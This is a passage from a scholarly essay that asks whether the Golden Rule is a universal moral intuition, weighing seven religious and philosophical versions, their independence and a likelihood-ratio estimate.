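| Jesus, Matthew 7:12 and Luke 6:31, about 80–90 CE | "Do to others as you would have them do to you" | Positive | Everyone, including enemies in Luke | The law and the prophets |
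| Jain *Sutrakritanga*, last centuries BCE | Treat all creatures as you would wish to be treated | Positive, but mainly about not harming | All living creatures | Part of the duty of non-violence |
| Muhammad, in a hadith (a report of his words), 7th century CE | A believer wishes for his brother what he wishes for himself | Positive, about wishes | The "brother", often a fellow Muslim | A condition of true belief |

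Several of these dates are uncertain. The story about Hillel comes from the Babylonian Talmud, which rabbis compiled some five centuries after his death. Confucius died in 479 BCE, but Brooks (2022), in *The Golden Rule*, dates this passage of the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, to about 301 BCE. If Brooks is right, later followers wrote it.

### How many of the seven agree

All seven sources count as a yes on the loose question of whether people should use their own likes and dislikes as a guide to how they treat others. Only the Gospels are a clear yes on the more detailed question of whether everyone should actively do for any other human being, including enemies and people of lower rank, what they would want done for themselves. Confucius comes closest to a no, because he recommended repaying kindness with kindness but injury with justice. The other five don't settle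 the detailed question and have to count as missing.

All seven could probably accept an intermediate version that forbids people to harm members of their own community in ways they themselves would resent. That agreement is substantive but much narrower than the rule most people have in mind.

Topel (1998) makes the strongest case that the likeness is partly verbal, in *The Tarnished Golden Rule (Luke 6:31)*. He argues that the negative wording only tells people to refrain from harm, while the positive wording also tells them to prevent harm, remove its causes and do good. In Jesus's parable, a Samaritan finds a man whom robbers have beaten, binds his wounds and pays for his care at an inn. The negative rule might forbid the Samaritan to walk past, but only the positive rule requires him to give this help, because anyone lying by the road would want it.

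Topel then examines the supposed Greek and Roman parallels and finds that each falls short. The Athenian orator Isocrates put the rule negatively, and Seneca put it positively but only about giving. Ovid made a request of one person rather than stating a general maxim. Topel concludes that Jesus's version had no precedent. But his definition requires a positive form, a general maxim, full mutuality and an altruistic motive, and each requirement can only remove candidates. A theologian arguing for uniqueness or an advocate arguing for unanimity can therefore get that result by adding or removing requirements.

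Early Christians don't seem to have cared much whether the rule was worded positively or negatively. Topel reports that the historian Albrecht Dihle listed 24 instances of the rule before Augustine, only six of them positive. Topel takes this to mean that Christians could not keep up such a radical teaching. A simpler explanation is that they thought the two wordings expressed one rule. Plaks (2015), in *Shining Ideal and Uncertain Reality*, finds that Jewish and Confucian writers also moved freely between the positive and negative forms. He adds that some people prefer the negative form because the positive one may encourage people to impose their own tastes on others.

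The difference in whom the rule covers is more serious. Wattles (1996) notes in *Confucian golden rule* that four of the five basic Confucian relationships join a superior to a subordinate. He cites the scholar David Nivison's observation that the Chinese verb in "do to others" suggests doing something to a person of lower rank. In *The Doctrine of the Mean*, a later Confucian text, a son should serve his father as he would require his own son to serve him. Seneca likewise told slave owners to treat inferiors as they would want superiors to treat them. An owner can follow that advice fully without asking whether he would want to be a slave.

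According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, people in traditional cultures took "others" to mean relevant others, such as relatives and members of their own class, sex or occupation. The article finds only a "family resemblance" among the many supposed versions and calls the rule "hardly universal".

### How the rule came to be chosen

People discuss the Golden Rule because it recurs. Nobody picked it in advance and then checked whether the world's moral teachers accepted it. Parrott (2018), in *The Golden Rule in Islam*, observes that its ubiquity has made it a focal point for dialogue between religions. This use goes back at least to the 1893 Parliament of Religions in Chicago, whose president, quoted by Braybrooke in *Interfaith's Foundational Document*, wanted "to make the Golden Rule the basis" for cooperation between people of different faiths. A well-known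 poster, Scarboro Missions' *The Golden Rule Across the World's Religions*, sets out versions from thirteen traditions, but no such poster exists for maxims found in only two.

Scholars also searched within each tradition. Topel writes that they have collected ancient parallels to Jesus's wording since the time of Grotius. The *Mahabharata* alone has something like 100,000 verses, so anyone who combs it for a particular sentiment will probably find it. Some collectors also accept loose matches. Scarboro Missions' *A history of Golden Rule ethics* starts with an Egyptian text from about 2000 BCE that advises doing things for someone who may do things for you, to get him to return the favour. Plaks warns that apologists have taken other statements out of context to defend one ethical system or another.

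Confucius, Hillel, Jesus and the *Mahabharata* poets all treated the rule as a summary of morality. This is better evidence than the rule's mere presence in each tradition, because someone searching a large book for parallels can't easily find one that was given such importance. Plaks finds these summaries surprising because they leave out doctrines that believers would normally think indispensable, such as the creation of the world in Judaism and ritual order in Confucianism.

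Some texts and teachers gave this place to other principles, however. Another passage of the *Mahabharata* says that non-violence contains every other duty, as an elephant's footprint contains those of smaller animals. Among the rabbis, Akiva called the command to love one's neighbour the great principle of the Torah, while Ben Azzai preferred a verse about the descendants of Adam.

### Reducing the list to independent sources

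The Jewish and Christian versions almost certainly share a source. Kister (2022), in *The Golden Rule and Ancient Jewish Biblical Exegesis*, argues that the versions from the rabbis, the Gospels, Paul and an early Christian manual called the *Didache* are variants of a single Jewish tradition, which combined a maxim (either the Golden Rule or the command in Leviticus to love one's neighbour) with the claim that this maxim sums up the Torah. So Hillel and Matthew count as one source, both for the rule and for its importance. The hadith came later, from a region where Muslims lived among Jews and Christians, so a cautious reader will count it as part of the same source.

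The three Indian texts should also be counted together, because Jains, Buddhists and the poets of the *Mahabharata* shared an ideal of non-violence and argued about it for centuries. That leaves three regions: China, India and the eastern Mediterranean.

Historians disagree about how the rule reached the Mediterranean. Dihle, whose 1962 study is still influential, found the earliest example in a Greek sophist's maxim and thought Jews had taken the rule from Greek culture. Topel replies that Dihle's earliest examples are policies of particular rulers, not general rules. If Jews arrived at the rule without Greek help, Isocrates would be a fourth source.

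Brooks argues that several versions of the Golden Rule share one origin. In his account, the rule began as a principle of fair dealing among traders who followed Mozi, a rival of the early Confucians. The Confucians first rejected it and later made it central. Traders then carried it west to the area around Antioch, where Matthew and Luke adopted it. He regards the versions in the Book of Tobit and the Hillel story as later Jewish versions written under Christian influence.

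His argument relies mainly on the similar wording and on the claim, in both places, that the rule is fundamental. It is possible, but two texts count against it. Isocrates wrote that people should not do to others what angers them when others do it to them in about 370 BCE, more than two centuries before the Silk Road opened. Philo, a Jewish philosopher in Alexandria, gave a version of the rule as Jewish law, and he died before Matthew or Luke wrote. (Philo's text survives only because a Christian bishop quoted it, so a determined sceptic could doubt that too.)

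The most plausible count is therefore three independent sources. It falls to two if Brooks is right about China and the Mediterranean, and rises to four if the Greek version counts separately.

### What the same teachers disagreed about

The traditions behind the seven texts disagree about a great deal:

- **God.** Jesus and Muhammad taught that one God created the world, while Jains and Buddhists recognise no creator.
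- **Animals.** Jains refuse to kill animals for food. Jewish and Islamic law regulate the killing but allow it.
- **War.** In the *Mahabharata*, the god Krishna urges a reluctant warrior to fight his own relatives. Jesus told his followers to turn the other cheek.
- **Family.** The Buddha left his wife and son to seek enlightenment, whereas Confucius made duties to the family the root of morality.

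Under Dellsén's condition, these disagreements are evidence of independence only where copying would have prevented them, and within India it plainly didn't. *Violence of Non-Violence* describes how Jain writers attacked Buddhist ideas of compassion, especially stories of extreme self-sacrifice, such as the one in which the future Buddha feeds himself to a hungry tigress. Jains and Buddhists could therefore share an inheritance, know each other's books well and still disagree about what compassion required.

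Agreement would be stronger evidence of a universal moral intuition if it came from someone whose worldview opposes the Golden Rule. Confucians' belief in rank gave them a reason to resist a rule that puts everyone on the same level, but they seem to have adapted the rule to fit the ranks, so an intuition had little resistance to overcome.

### A likelihood ratio for the rule

The hypothesis is that people everywhere have an intuition that supports the loose version of the rule. The evidence is that each independent tradition stated the rule prominently. The table shows how much this evidence should change a reader's confidence in the hypothesis, with the odds multiplied once for each independent source.

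| | Generous | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources (assumption) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that a tradition features the rule if the intuition exists (assumption) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same chance if it does not exist (assumption) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 13 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Starting probability of the intuition (assumption) | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Final probability | 77% | 22% | 2.2% |

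In the strict column, the starting probability of 2 per cent allows for people having picked this rule out of many maxims because it recurs, and the figure of 0.9 allows for scholars having searched each literature for something like it. The 0.9 also allows for the rule's usefulness, since a teacher who wants people to live together peacefully needs a short test of conduct, and "how would you like it?" is an obvious one.

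That last assumption matters more than the number of sources. With the rest of the generous column unchanged, cutting the sources from four to two lowers the final probability from 77 to 47 per cent. Keeping four sources but raising the chance of finding the rule without an intuition from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it to 24 per cent. It would therefore be more useful to know how often a moral tradition of any size lacks the rule than to know who borrowed it from whom, which is what historians have mostly argued about. We can't learn this from the lists of parallels because they leave out the traditions where nobody found the rule.

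The calculation does not apply to the detailed version of the rule, for which the seven texts supply one clear yes.

### Reciprocity and the rule

Curry and colleagues' finding that many societies approve of reciprocity does not show that those societies accept the Golden Rule. Reciprocity, such as repaying a debt or taking revenge, is a response to what someone else has done, whereas the Golden Rule, as Topel points out, concerns how to act first and takes no account of how the other person has behaved. A farmer who never again helps a neighbour who broke a promise is practising reciprocity, but may well be breaking the Golden Rule.

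In *Altruism and the Golden Rule*, Goodman reports a similar contrast from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the theory of reciprocal altruism teaches us to benefit only people who are likely to benefit us later, while the Golden Rule teaches us to be "suckers" who benefit anyone. Goodman objects that the theory is part of sociobiology and doesn't teach people how to behave. He is right, because the theory explains how helping evolved. For the same reason, evidence that people return favours is not evidence that they accept the Golden Rule.

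People could also follow something like the Golden Rule without having any duty to reciprocate. The Navajo may be an example, if the ethnographer who reported that they regard help as free was right.

The distinction is not always clear, even in the Gospels. *'Love Your Enemies,' the Golden Rule, and Ancient Reciprocity (Luke 6:27-35)* (2003) notes that the rule adds a hint of reciprocity to a passage about loving enemies, where it seems out of place. The theologian Rudolf Bultmann thought the rule expressed "naive egoism", though many others disagree. If scholars can't settle whether this one sentence is about exchange, a coder working quickly through sixty societies has little chance of making the distinction.

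Ordinary upbringing would be a better place to look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as a way of teaching children: a mother asks a child who has hurt someone, "How would you feel if?" Researchers could find out whether adults in societies without written philosophy correct children this way, even when the victim is an outsider. Finding that they do in ten such societies would be stronger evidence than finding the rule in ten more scriptures. Plaks mentions that similar sayings occur in oral folk wisdom, which is encouraging, but scattered proverbs do not show how widely people apply them.

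The teachers give mixed evidence about whether ordinary people find the rule intuitive. When a disciple said that he did not want to do to others what he did not want them to do to him, Confucius replied that this was beyond the disciple. Plaks suspects that teachers often meant the rule to shake listeners out of their complacency. A rule that startles people may not already be intuitive to them. But people also need reminding of things they accept and fail to do, so teachers might have preached the rule whether or not their listeners found it intuitive.

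### The case for universality

The most prominent modern appeal to the agreement is the Parliament of the World's Religions' *Towards a Global Ethic* (1993). It states the rule in both forms and describes it as a principle that is "found and has persisted in many religious and ethical traditions", though not in all. The declaration also says that religions often have "very different bases" for deciding what is right. The Swiss theologian Hans Küng drafted the text with input from nearly 200 scholars, and 143 religious leaders signed it, according to the introduction to Küng's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993).

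Those 143 signatures were not independent judgements, because the leaders were responding to one draft at one meeting, much as UNESCO's respondents had reacted to a list of rights. Hinduism Today's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993) reports that they did not accept Küng's text "as is", because it needed more work to reflect their differences and they wanted to help write it. Weltethos' *Global Ethic Standards* also describes intense debate and objections, but says the participants eventually agreed on a common document. The declaration calls for equal partnership between men and women and for disarmament, which many of the same traditions did not teach for most of their history. The signatures are therefore better evidence of what religious leaders could endorse in 1993 than of an ancient consensus.

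Gensler (2013), in *Ethics and the Golden Rule*, treats the rule as a unifying element among Eastern and Western religions. The strongest support for this is his point, in an essay quoted by GCGI, that Jesus, Hillel and Confucius all used the rule to summarise their ethics. Jesus and Hillel count as one source, but that still leaves two traditions with no proven contact that agree on the rule's importance as well as its content.

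Wattles adds that the Confucians shared more than the rule's wording, since they developed the practice of comparing oneself with another person and imagining oneself in that person's place. The philosopher Mencius advised a king who had pitied an ox to extend the same feeling to his people. He also taught that respect for the elders of one's own family should extend to other people's elders. Mozi went further and urged people to regard other families and states as their own. These passages answer part of the objection about rank, since they show Chinese thinkers extending concern beyond the family, as Jesus did when he told his listeners to love their enemies. They don't show that most Chinese people agreed, and Mozi's followers and the Confucians argued bitterly about how far such concern should go.

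On Norenzayan and Heine's scale, the case supports at most an existential universal. People everywhere may be able to use their own reactions to judge how to treat others, and may sometimes think that they ought to. Even this claim goes well beyond the few literate regions that the evidence comes from. The case does not support a functional universal, because Confucians used the rule to regulate relations between ranks, while Jains used it to protect animals. The texts give no evidence about accessibility. Most people now use the name "Golden Rule" for a demanding rule that requires everyone to do good to strangers and enemies. The seven texts give no good reason to think that this rule is universal at any level.
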